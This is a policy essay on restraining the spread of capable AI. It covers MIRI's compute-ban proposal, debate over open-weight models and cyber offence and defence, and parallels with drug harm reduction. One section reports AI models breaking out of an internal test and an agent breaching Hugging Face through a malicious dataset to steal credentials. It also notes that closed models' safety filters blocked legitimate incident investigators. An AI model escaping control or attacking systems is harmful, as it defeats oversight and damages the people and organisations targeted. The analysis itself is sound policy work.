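The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worries mainly that people will lose control of AI altogether. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI later, not whether they should do so now. He has in mind an international agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather chips into monitored data centres, limit research that would undermine the ban, and let states check on one another.

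Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement much harder or impossible, and judges whether governments could undo each one.

| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in training efficiency; new kinds of AI that need far less training computation; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can run and copy itself without people |
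| Difficult | Chips too scattered to track; chip production too scattered to track; training across many small clusters; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways of fooling chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett argues that training a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to undo, even if its developer never releases it. During training, a developer keeps many copies of the weights on different machines and saves intermediate versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive. Even if a developer deleted every copy, nobody has a method of proving that to a rival state.

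Containing a finished model is also a much larger job than preventing its training. Barnett puts the training of a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Inspectors can enforce a limit on training by concentrating on large data centres, which are hard to hide, but to contain a finished model they have to watch every small cluster that could run it, and published weights could be on any of them.

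Limits on training weaken too, because the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates of the fall that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes an estimate that the cost falls a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year, which is close to the slow end. Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips today. With the same type of chip and the same training time, it would need only eight after about six and a half years at 3-fold a year, but after less than two years at 60-fold, and a government can't plan much on a range this wide.

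Barnett would also restrict the research, and he thinks some such limits are necessary for restraint to last more than a few months. One method he mentions is keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He is right that the ban would otherwise erode, but this is also the most intrusive part of his proposal.

His advice for now is milder. Governments should require location trackers in new chips, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying it, and keep chip manufacturing in a few places. He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. That is reasonable for measures that impose little burden, but this conclusion doesn't help governments decide when precautions have gone far enough.

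Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, despite the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium. Barnett's nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced AI chip, which only a few factories make. The comparison works fairly well for training the largest models but badly for running finished ones. Barnett would let people go on running existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

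### Amodei on open weights

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something narrower than a ban on open-weight models. In July 2026 the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley, and US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies defended open weights in a letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), by noting that open-source software now supports most of the internet. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed it, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

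Amodei replied three days later in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He expected that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the Targetedness Ratio of such a ban would be close to zero.

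His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has, then uses it for permanent military superiority or deep repression at home. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and he thinks the worst model might be one a developer trains in secret for the Chinese army. His second concern is the misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models whose own goals go wrong. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here, since developers can't monitor or withdraw them.

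Amodei supports three measures. The United States should refuse to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so needs far fewer chips. Finally, every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails, but the tests would have little point unless failure could at least delay the model's release.

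This amounts to restricting capabilities instead of a category of model, which fits the Misuse-Use Tradeoff well. The weak point is jurisdiction. Amodei says that testing must be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because they threaten China too. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 a few weeks after his post, which is some evidence that Chinese developers will accept a short delay, but a two-week delay gives defenders very little time.

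He agreed with the industry letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worries that an attacker with a capable model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. He wants testing to settle such questions.

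Anthropic sells closed models, so its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a commercial interest in this debate. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics think scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei's opposition to a ban that would have helped his company counts somewhat in his favour. Still, mandatory tests would probably be harder on open developers, who can't repair a safeguard after release as closed developers can.

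### What falling costs leave open

Supporters of restriction mostly accept Toner's point that a given capability keeps getting cheaper to match, but they dispute how much follows from it.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. More people can reach an old level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. For example, training an image-recognition model to a given accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Cheaper training also lets a company with a very large budget reach a higher level than before, which is the performance effect. As long as performance has no ceiling, the biggest spenders stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

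Governments could still restrict access to the next dangerous capability after an earlier one has spread. GLM-5.3's hacking ability is public, but a more dangerous ability would probably appear first at a few large companies, where a government could require tests and act before a release. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

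Falling costs also explain only part of the recent spread. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 and then chose to publish the weights, and Pilz and colleagues note that such releases let everyone else skip the cost of training. If the few companies able to build such models all kept them private, others would have to wait until training became cheap enough. Toner herself says that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. That is still much longer than the four to seven months by which open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking.

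Restricting access to a capability delays its spread only until one developer publishes a model that has it. American rules alone can therefore do little to delay Chinese models, except by making them harder to build, which is the purpose of chip controls.

Delay is most valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new capability would cause 1,000 successful attacks in its first year of wide availability, and defenders' progress halves the number every year after that. The total approaches 2,000. If release comes a year later and defenders work through that year, the attacks start at 500 and the total approaches 1,000. If defenders start work only after the release, the total still approaches 2,000 and the delay only postpones the attacks. A delay also keeps the capability from the many attackers who can neither train such a model nor steal one, though the best-funded state agencies may get it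 before release.

### Where the two sides still disagree

Advocates of restriction have conceded a good deal. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer reducing harm or responding to it over restricting a capability. Pilz and colleagues tell governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities being widely available. They suggest that large developers use their best models to build defences, and want them to give early warning of harmful capabilities. Toner values limited delay, so she and the advocates of restriction differ on hacking and fraud mostly over how long a delay is practical.

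The sharper disagreement is over capabilities that defenders might never catch up with. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept that better defensive technology may avoid some risks. But relying on it would require a working defence against every weapon of mass destruction, which they consider a very strong requirement. Threats of retaliation don't deter people who are willing to die in the attack. Pilz and colleagues also want governments to prepare, in advance, ways to restrict the spread of such capabilities.

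Toner's objection to controlling a fixed capability applies no matter how dangerous the capability is. She exempts the frontier and the loss of human control that most worries MIRI. But the exemption doesn't last, because within a few years today's frontier becomes a fixed level that is cheap to reach. Barnett proposes preventing the most dangerous models from being trained, so that no one has to contain them. That requires the United States and China to open their data centres to each other's inspectors. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, but doubts today's leaders would agree to the same for AI.

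## The case for giving everyone the same tools

Some people who work on computer security think restricting access to capable AI models increases the danger. They expect attackers to get these models whatever governments do, so they think restrictions mostly hold back the people who fix software and guard networks. Some of them want everyone to have access to closed models that the developer monitors, while others want the weights published. Arguments for monitored access do not always support publishing weights.

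### Who loses when a model stays private

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Joshua Saxe argues that finding a software flaw is the same task for attackers and defenders. An attacker can use the flaw to break in, and the software's maker can repair it, ideally before release. The effect of a new model therefore depends on who adopts it and how fast. Saxe started Meta's team for testing the hacking abilities of its best models and has since co-founded a security company, so he probably benefits if defenders buy more AI.

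Saxe thinks defenders start with the advantage. They far outnumber attackers and own far more of the processors that run AI. They also control the code under attack, so a company can run every bug-finding tool on its software before launch. In *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, a ChinaTalk interview from the summer of 2026, he said a Google team had found and fixed thousands of bugs, which he thought were in Chrome, apparently before attackers could exploit them.

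Defenders also have more room to improve than attackers. According to Saxe, a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, as organisations that pay for simulated break-ins find out. Because these attacks nearly always succeed, AI can't improve them much, but it could greatly improve the defences that usually fail to stop them.

Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, Saxe explained that attackers had until then made limited use of the best AI agents because closed providers kept logs. A criminal could open fake accounts and word requests cleverly, but if anyone later discovered an account, the logs would expose the criminal's methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because a gang could run it privately on eight data-centre processors in a warehouse. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept a monitored tool from most defenders while attackers had an unmonitored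 one a few months behind it. Saxe concludes that companies should offer their strongest closed models widely, watch for abuse and respond to it quickly.

He also wants American companies to publish the weights of stronger models, but for a different reason. He concedes that such releases would give attackers more capability "in the shadows", but he is more worried about Chinese models running commands on the servers of democratic countries. He asks readers to imagine that 80% of AI use in those countries depended on models under Beijing's indirect control. His argument is about who supplies the software, and it doesn't show that published weights help defenders against criminals.

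In the industry letter that Microsoft published in July, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' so that they can simulate attacks, and that many teams working with open models will find and repair more flaws.

A break-in that month gave their case some support. An AI agent got into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, through a malicious dataset, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with leading closed models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting real attack commands from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.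 The attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* reports that the attackers were two OpenAI models that broke out of an internal test. The case is therefore weak evidence about what criminals do with open weights, but good evidence that defenders need a model they control. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Providers could exempt approved investigators from their filters, but ORF Middle East objects that only a few hundred organisations have approved access to the most capable American models, and nobody can list the next victims in advance. OpenAI prefers to give defenders advanced AI during the adaptation buffer, which it calls a "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026). When OpenAI published this in October, GLM-5.3's weights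 had been public for nearly two months, so the window for abilities at that level had already closed.

Saxe's reassurance about attackers is weaker than the rest of his argument. He says AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming crime. But he also told ChinaTalk that ransomware gangs are businesses, and that there is no reason to expect one in Belarus to adopt AI faster than a consulting firm does. If so, crime may not have changed yet only because the gangs have been slow to adopt the tools. He advised policymakers to plan as if there were a one-in-three chance that attackers suddenly get large numbers of AI agents and scale up dramatically.

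### Lambert on an open release of Mythos

In April, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, considered what would have happened if anyone could have downloaded Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he relied on two barriers, delay and cost. He estimated that open models would take 6 to 18 months to match closed ones, and called that delay a blessing. He also guessed that a model of Mythos's size would need about a hundred data-centre processors, at something like $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run it than could download it. Both barriers turned out lower than he expected, since GLM-5.3 arrived early and produced Firefox exploits cheaply.

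Around the start of October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had accidentally come out as open weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the threshold that made Mythos alarming, yet he saw little public evidence of change more than a month after the release. He expected more incidents and said a leak would be bad for society, but thought it would speed up existing risks without creating a new kind.

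The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what a leak in April would have done. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview to repair software for more than four months. An April leak would have given them no such head start.

Lambert then reconsidered after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), he wrote that he largely stood by the earlier piece but was nervous about it, and that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He admitted that he should have defined "fine" and was no longer sure it was the right word. He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had talked reasonably about a new era of instability, and he now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software.

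Lambert still argues that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 could steal files from anyone who visited a certain web page, but an attacker would still have to set up the page and get people to visit it. He thinks people are good at muddling through such problems, and that open models provide some balance between attack and defence. At the end of October he thought the chaos was confined to organisations that run large digital products. His claim would be much harder to defend if public infrastructure started to fail.

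### Public money and an antitrust trade

In June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable, a constrained version of Mythos that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. Security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* that a ban at best delays the problem briefly. Much of a system's power comes from its harness, the software that lets a model run commands. A company in Prague had reproduced the few Anthropic hacking results that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller model and a more sophisticated harness. Improving a harness doesn't require a data centre, so limits on chips would do little to prevent it.

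Schneier thinks a delay could be useful if countries used it to agree on what to do, but he sees no institution that could bring them together. He therefore proposes an "AI public option". It would fund open models whose origins and biases the public can examine, and open-source harnesses that give up some power for safety. He argues that companies now choose between speed, intelligence and security in secret. His case is mostly about accountability. He admits that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI for harm. Users could remove the safeguards from a publicly funded model as easily as from any other. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* connects accountability more closely to defence. It warns that the focus on keeping bad actors out gives a few Silicon Valley companies more power and leaves infrastructure poorly protected.

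*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes a trade to get leading AI companies to release open models. Those companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including distillation of their models. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms. The paper proposes granting this protection, known as a safe harbour. In return, any company that claimed it would publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would not protect a company from liability for what people did with the weights.

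According to the Manhattan Institute paper, developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too sporadic to plan around. It also warns that the Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards. A model that failed the evaluation would presumably stay closed, so the proposal is closer to Amodei's mandatory tests than to giving everyone the same tools.

### Legal supply and the iron law of prohibition

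Drug reformers similarly argue that people who will use a drug anyway are safer with a regulated legal supply of known strength and content. British Columbia tried a version of this by letting doctors prescribe opioids to people who would otherwise buy street drugs. Many reformers also cite the "iron law of prohibition", the claim that bans push users to stronger and less supervised products.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, illustrates the claim with fentanyl. As governments restricted one opioid after another, traffickers moved to more potent drugs that were easier to hide and smuggle and yielded more doses. R Street cites electronic cigarettes as an example of lost supervision. The US Food and Drug Administration approved only a few products, unauthorised imports filled the shops, and regulators have no way to recall the dangerous ones. These examples illustrate the law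 but do not test it. Alcohol prohibition, which R Street also discusses, had mixed results. Drinking fell sharply, then rose again and settled somewhat below its earlier level, while contaminated liquor killed or paralysed some drinkers.

The part of the law about supervision seems to fit AI. When safety filters blocked Hugging Face's staff, they switched to an open model that no provider was watching. The part about strength fits badly. Smugglers prefer potent drugs because every extra gram adds to the risk, but a model file is easy to move however capable it is. Defenders without access to Mythos Preview had to use weaker models. Open models are improving quickly, but competition between developers is enough to explain that.

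The argument for legal supply is also weaker for AI. Legal supply protects a drug buyer from a contaminated dose, but a hospital is no safer if its attacker uses a well-tested American model. A pharmacy can also keep records, refuse a customer and withdraw a bad batch. A closed model behind a monitored service works much like that, but published weights are more like the unauthorised e-cigarettes, since nobody can recall them. The drug comparison therefore supports Saxe's call for wide monitored access better than his call for more open weights. Legitimate users who will download some open model anyway would still be better off with a tested one, which is a narrower argument for open weights.

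### One opening against many

The main objection is that equal access does not give equal capacity to act. An attacker needs one flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender must find and fix many. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe a more precise result from Garfinkel and Dafoe, that further investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. The defender gains at high investment because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, and a defender who looks hard enough can find nearly all of them.

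Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have tools that find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker is left with an average of 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws. If the defender fixes only a third of the flaws it finds, the average is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/3).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes a third |
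|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 42 |
| 90% | 9 | 63 |
| 99% | 1 | 66 |

When everyone's tools improve, the attacker benefits at first, even against a diligent defender, and the program becomes safer only later. If the defender fixes a third of the flaws, the program becomes less safe with every improvement. In practice, two sides using the same model would tend to find the same flaws, which helps a diligent defender but does little for one who leaves the flaws open.

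Many organisations neglect basic security. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. They argue that this neglect used to be a fairly reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes small targets worth attacking. This weakens Saxe's point that a good team can already break into any organisation, because no team had the time to break into all of them.

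His comparison of processors has a similar problem. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they must protect, while attackers can afford to use it on the one part they target. Google's processors do protect a school that uses Chrome and installs the updates, but they don't fix a badly configured login page on the school's own server.

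Saxe concedes much of this. He told ChinaTalk that AI favours defence if defenders deploy it ideally, but that a regional hospital network may have only an IT person or two, and that such organisations are often the victims. He wants defenders to use AI to clear up old weaknesses such as exposed administration pages and outdated software. But organisations could have fixed most of these years ago without AI, so a better model will help them only if it makes the work much cheaper or does it for them. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn thinks expert-level AI could give small organisations the skilled defenders they can't afford now, though it would give more attackers the same expertise. He collected nine published arguments for attackers having the advantage and nine for defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI will help.

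Supporters of harm reduction, restricted access and wider access disagree about whether harm can fall even if availability doesn't, and whether restricting supply still helps after a capability has spread. They also disagree about how to measure success, and whether accepting the spread of one capability makes the next more likely to spread.

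## What drug and public-health policy shows about lowering harm without lowering use

Since the 1980s, health services have tried to make drug use less dangerous without first reducing it. Studies of the results leave little doubt that harm can fall while a drug stays just as available. How far it falls across a whole city or country is harder to tell, because communities tend to open programmes when their drug problem is getting worse, and governments have seldom assigned programmes at random.

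### Clean needles, methadone and prescribed heroin

Hepatitis C spreads mainly through shared needles, and two common measures against it act on different parts of the total-harm formula. A needle programme gives people sterile equipment, so each injection is less likely to infect them. Opioid substitution therapy gives them an oral medicine such as methadone, so they inject less often. Platt, Minozzi and colleagues (2017) reviewed 28 studies of the two measures in *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission*, written for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. On average, about 19 in every 100 participants caught the virus each year.

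People on substitution therapy had half the infection risk of people who were not, and the estimate was fairly precise (a reduction of 37% to 60%, from 12 studies). The result for needle programmes was much less clear. Regular users had a 21% lower risk, but the margin of error ran from a 61% reduction to a 61% increase. In European studies alone, the reduction was 76%. People with both regular access to clean needles and substitution therapy had a 74% lower risk, though only three studies covered the combination.

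None of these estimates comes from a randomised trial, and Platt and colleagues judged 24 of the 28 studies to be at serious or critical risk of bias. People who enter treatment and stay in it may also be more careful in other ways. The result for substitution therapy still held when the reviewers removed the weakest studies.

These findings somewhat weaken the case for leaving use entirely alone, because the measure with the firmer evidence works partly by making people inject less. Needle programmes, which only make each injection safer, have mixed results against hepatitis C, probably partly because the virus also spreads through shared containers, filters and rinse water. The evidence that needle programmes prevent HIV is stronger, as Platt and colleagues acknowledge.

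Supervised heroin treatment goes further, because the clinic supplies the drug. Patients get pharmaceutical heroin of known strength and no longer depend on street dealers. Two randomised Dutch trials compared a year of methadone alone with methadone plus heroin in people for whom other treatments had repeatedly failed. According to *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*, 55.5% of those given heroin to inject responded, against 31.2% on methadone alone. In the trial of inhaled heroin, the figures were 49.7% and 26.9%. So for roughly one patient in four, adding heroin produced a response that methadone alone would not have.

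John Strang and colleagues ran a similar six-month randomised trial at three British sites. *‘This is hardcore’*, an interview study of patients in Middlesbrough, reports that patients prescribed heroin in the trial used less street heroin and stayed in treatment longer than those on ordinary substitution therapy. Because researchers assigned treatment at random, these trials are the clearest evidence that harm can fall while people keep getting the drug. But they cover only a small group of severely dependent people, and the benefit depends on continued supply. When the Dutch trials ended and the prescriptions stopped, 94 of the 115 patients who had responded got worse quickly.

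### Supervised consumption

At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs they have already bought, and staff can step in if they overdose. North America's first official site opened in Vancouver in September 2003. Marshall, Milloy and colleagues (2011), in *Reduction in overdose mortality*, used coroners' records to compare overdose deaths before and after the opening, within 500 metres of the site and in the rest of the city. They chose that distance because more than 70% of the site's daily users lived within it.

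The death rate fell by 35% near the site and by 9.3% in the rest of the city. The researchers found no sign that methadone treatment had expanded faster near the site, which could have explained the difference. But the finding depends on a small number of deaths. Thirty-three people died near the site in the 27 months after it opened, about 13 fewer than if the death rate there had fallen only as much as in the rest of the city. The margin of error for the 35% fall runs from zero to 57.7%.

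Later research is less encouraging about effects on whole populations. Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, found six studies, all Canadian, from the years after 2016, when overdose deaths in North America rose steeply. The two that used proper comparison groups, one in British Columbia and one in Ontario, found no effect on deaths across the province. Some cities seemed to benefit, including London and Thunder Bay in Ontario. In Edmonton, Alberta, about six fewer people a month died after sites opened, but that study had no comparison group. The British Columbia study left out the Vancouver neighbourhood with the most deaths because the researchers could find nowhere similar enough to compare it with.

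Supervised consumption sites seem to keep the people inside them safe, but they cover too little drug use to make a visible difference to total deaths. Staff at Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024, and no one is known to have died on the premises. But the sites in Ontario cover less than 1% of risky drug use in the province. Even if they removed all danger from that 1%, deaths in the province would fall by about 1%, which is too little for a statistical study to detect. Most people who die of an overdose are at home and alone. Many now smoke their drugs, which few sites allow.

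### Naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose within minutes by blocking opioid receptors. Any benefit comes from making overdoses less likely to be fatal, since the drug doesn't prevent them. Most American states used to require a doctor's prescription for naloxone, and since about 2010 they have gradually relaxed the rules.

Rahi Abouk, Rosalie Liccardo Pacula and David Powell used data from 2005 to 2016 to compare states that changed their naloxone laws at different times. They found that fatal opioid overdoses fell by 27% in the second year after a state let pharmacists supply naloxone on their own authority, and by 34% in later years (RAND, *Allowing Pharmacists to Directly Dispense Opioid Antidote Can Sharply Cut Opioid*, 2019). Laws that encouraged distribution without giving pharmacists that authority had very little effect. Only nine states had the stronger law by 2016, so the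 large estimates are based on a few states where the law was still new.

Powell and Pacula have since revised this account with Evan Peet in *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (2024). They separated the years before and after February 2016, when a naloxone nasal spray called Narcan reached the market. Until then a bystander usually had to draw the drug from a vial into a syringe and inject it, while anyone can use the spray without training. They found that the pharmacy laws alone added only 1.41 naloxone claims per 100,000 residents each quarter and had no significant effect on deaths on average. In the same states, Narcan added a further 9.20 claims, and deaths began to fall. Deaths fell even more in states that passed their laws after Narcan arrived.

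This probably explains why earlier studies disagreed, since they mixed years when the laws could do little with years when they could do more. A practical lesson is that permission to use a safeguard achieves little if the safeguard is hard to use. But Peet and colleagues counted only deaths from non-synthetic opioids, so their count leaves out fentanyl, which now accounts for most American overdose deaths.

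The HEALing Communities Study tested a broader package in a trial that randomly divided 67 badly affected communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio, with 8.2 million adults in total, into two groups. One group began at once to expand naloxone distribution, medication for addiction, safer prescribing and campaigns to reduce stigma, while the other waited. *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths* (Freisthler, Chahine and colleagues, 2024) reports an overdose death rate 8% lower in the first group, with a margin of error from 22% lower to 7% higher. The study's main analysis, which counted only opioid deaths, found a 9% difference.

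The trial failed to show that the package saved lives, but a modest benefit would fit the data. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Communities That HEAL intervention does not reduce opioid related mortality*, communities had only 38% of the measures in place before the period in which researchers counted deaths. The pandemic disrupted the work, fentanyl was spreading, and some of the waiting communities adopted similar measures on their own. The result is still a warning against extrapolating from the best studies of single measures, because well-funded teams worked in each place for more than two years and could not produce the large reductions that some comparisons between states had suggested.

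### Cases that went wrong or remain in dispute

Low-tar cigarettes are the clearest failure. Manufacturers put small holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air, so the machines that measured tar recorded much lower values. But smokers also got less nicotine per puff. To make up for it, they took more and deeper puffs or covered the holes with their lips and fingers, and they inhaled roughly as much tar as before. Low-tar brands probably also made matters worse by giving worried smokers an alternative to quitting.

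People have a reason to undo a safeguard when it makes a product less appealing to them. Low-tar cigarettes removed some of what smokers wanted, whereas clean needles and naloxone kept on hand don't weaken the effect of heroin. AI safety filters that also block legitimate work could create the same problem as low-tar cigarettes. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, switched to an open model after closed ones refused to analyse an attack.

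Needle exchange has become more controversial since fentanyl spread. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) compared 79 American counties where 86 programmes opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2% after an opening, but opioid deaths rose by two or three a year per county. The rise was largest in rural counties and after fentanyl arrived. Packham suggests that free supplies make injecting cheaper, that the sites connect users with one another, and that users may take a programme as a sign that the police will be lenient.

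Stacey McKenna of the R Street Institute thinks overdose deaths may have prompted places to open syringe programmes. She writes in *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real World Drug Environments* that fentanyl reached different places at different times, and that local health workers who saw it coming would have pushed to open a programme. In Packham's data, deaths jumped the year a programme opened and fell substantially after a year or two, which fits that explanation fairly well. Some programmes had operated informally before their official opening date. Packham's list may also have missed programmes that closed before 2017. If those were in places where the need had passed, the remaining counties would look worse than they should.

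McKenna's objections considerably weaken Packham's finding but do not refute it. Packham may have found a real effect in places where programmes supplied needles but little naloxone or treatment. A clean needle reduces the risk of infection but not of overdose, so if a programme encouraged even slightly more injecting, overdose deaths would rise in proportion.

The evidence on British Columbia's prescribed opioids is also in dispute. Researchers who followed individual patients found lower death rates in the period after patients received a prescription. Researchers who compared the whole province with other provinces found more hospital admissions for opioid poisoning and no clear change in deaths. Both findings could be right, because patients with a supply of known strength may be safer while some of their tablets reach people who would not otherwise have taken opioids. The patient studies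 can't detect harm to those people, and the provincial comparisons can't easily separate the policy's effects from those of the pandemic and the changing street supply.

### Testing risk compensation

Packham's explanation is a form of risk compensation, which economists often call moral hazard. The best-known claim about it in drug policy concerns naloxone. Doleac and Mukherjee compared places before and after states relaxed their naloxone laws, first in a 2018 working paper, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, and then in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022). They found more emergency room visits for opioids, more opioid-related theft and no measurable net reduction in deaths. In the 2018 version, they concluded that the pattern was consistent with riskier drug use and estimated that deaths in the Midwest rose by 14%. In terms of the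 formula, that would mean extra uses cancelled the whole reduction in harm per use.

In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) found that the study had wrong dates for some of the laws, invalid statistical tests, and Google search data whose origin he could not verify. After correcting the problems, he found no increase in emergency admissions for opioids. He also told Filter (*Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*) that the hospital data had gaps for 15 states and that figures for ten states did not match those in the original. Filter campaigns for harm reduction, but the replication appeared in an economics journal.

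Research on Narcan gives another reason to doubt the moral-hazard explanation. Doleac and Mukherjee may have been right that the early laws had no measurable effect on deaths. But if those laws led pharmacies to dispense only one or two extra doses a quarter per 100,000 residents, few people who used opioids can have known about the laws, let alone changed their habits because of them.

Abouk and his colleagues also found about 15% more emergency visits for nonfatal overdoses. Some increase is a sign of success, since people who would have died now reach hospital. But averted deaths can't account for all of it unless deaths were common relative to visits. If hospitals saw ten nonfatal overdoses for every death, saving a third of the people who would have died would raise visits by only about 3%. The rest might come from bystanders who gave naloxone and then called an ambulance as instructed,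 or from more drug use, but the researchers could not tell.

Even if the entire 15% increase reflects extra drug use, deaths still fell by 34%, so the chance of dying per use must have fallen by about 43%. At that lower risk, use would have had to rise by about 74%, nearly five times the 15% increase, to bring deaths back to their earlier level.

For the other estimates, the last column of this table shows how much use would have to rise to cancel the benefit, if harm rises in proportion to use. The estimates already include any extra use that occurred during the study, so this rise would come on top of that.

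| Measure and outcome | Fall in harm | Further rise in use that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution therapy, hepatitis C (Platt and colleagues) | 50% | 100% |
| Substitution therapy and clean needles, hepatitis C (Platt and colleagues) | 74% | 285% |
| Needle exchange, HIV (Packham's highest estimate) | 18.2% | 22% |
| Supervised site, overdose deaths nearby (Marshall and colleagues) | 35% | 54% |
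| Pharmacists' authority to supply naloxone, opioid deaths (RAND) | 34% | 52% |

Drug use seems unlikely to rise enough to reach most of these thresholds. None of the studies suggests that people on methadone double their injecting, and the therapy works by reducing it. The threshold for needle exchange and HIV is low enough to worry about. The table also makes measures that reach few people look better than they are. If a site made 1% of a province's drug use perfectly safe, a rise of about 1% in use elsewhere would cancel the entire benefit.

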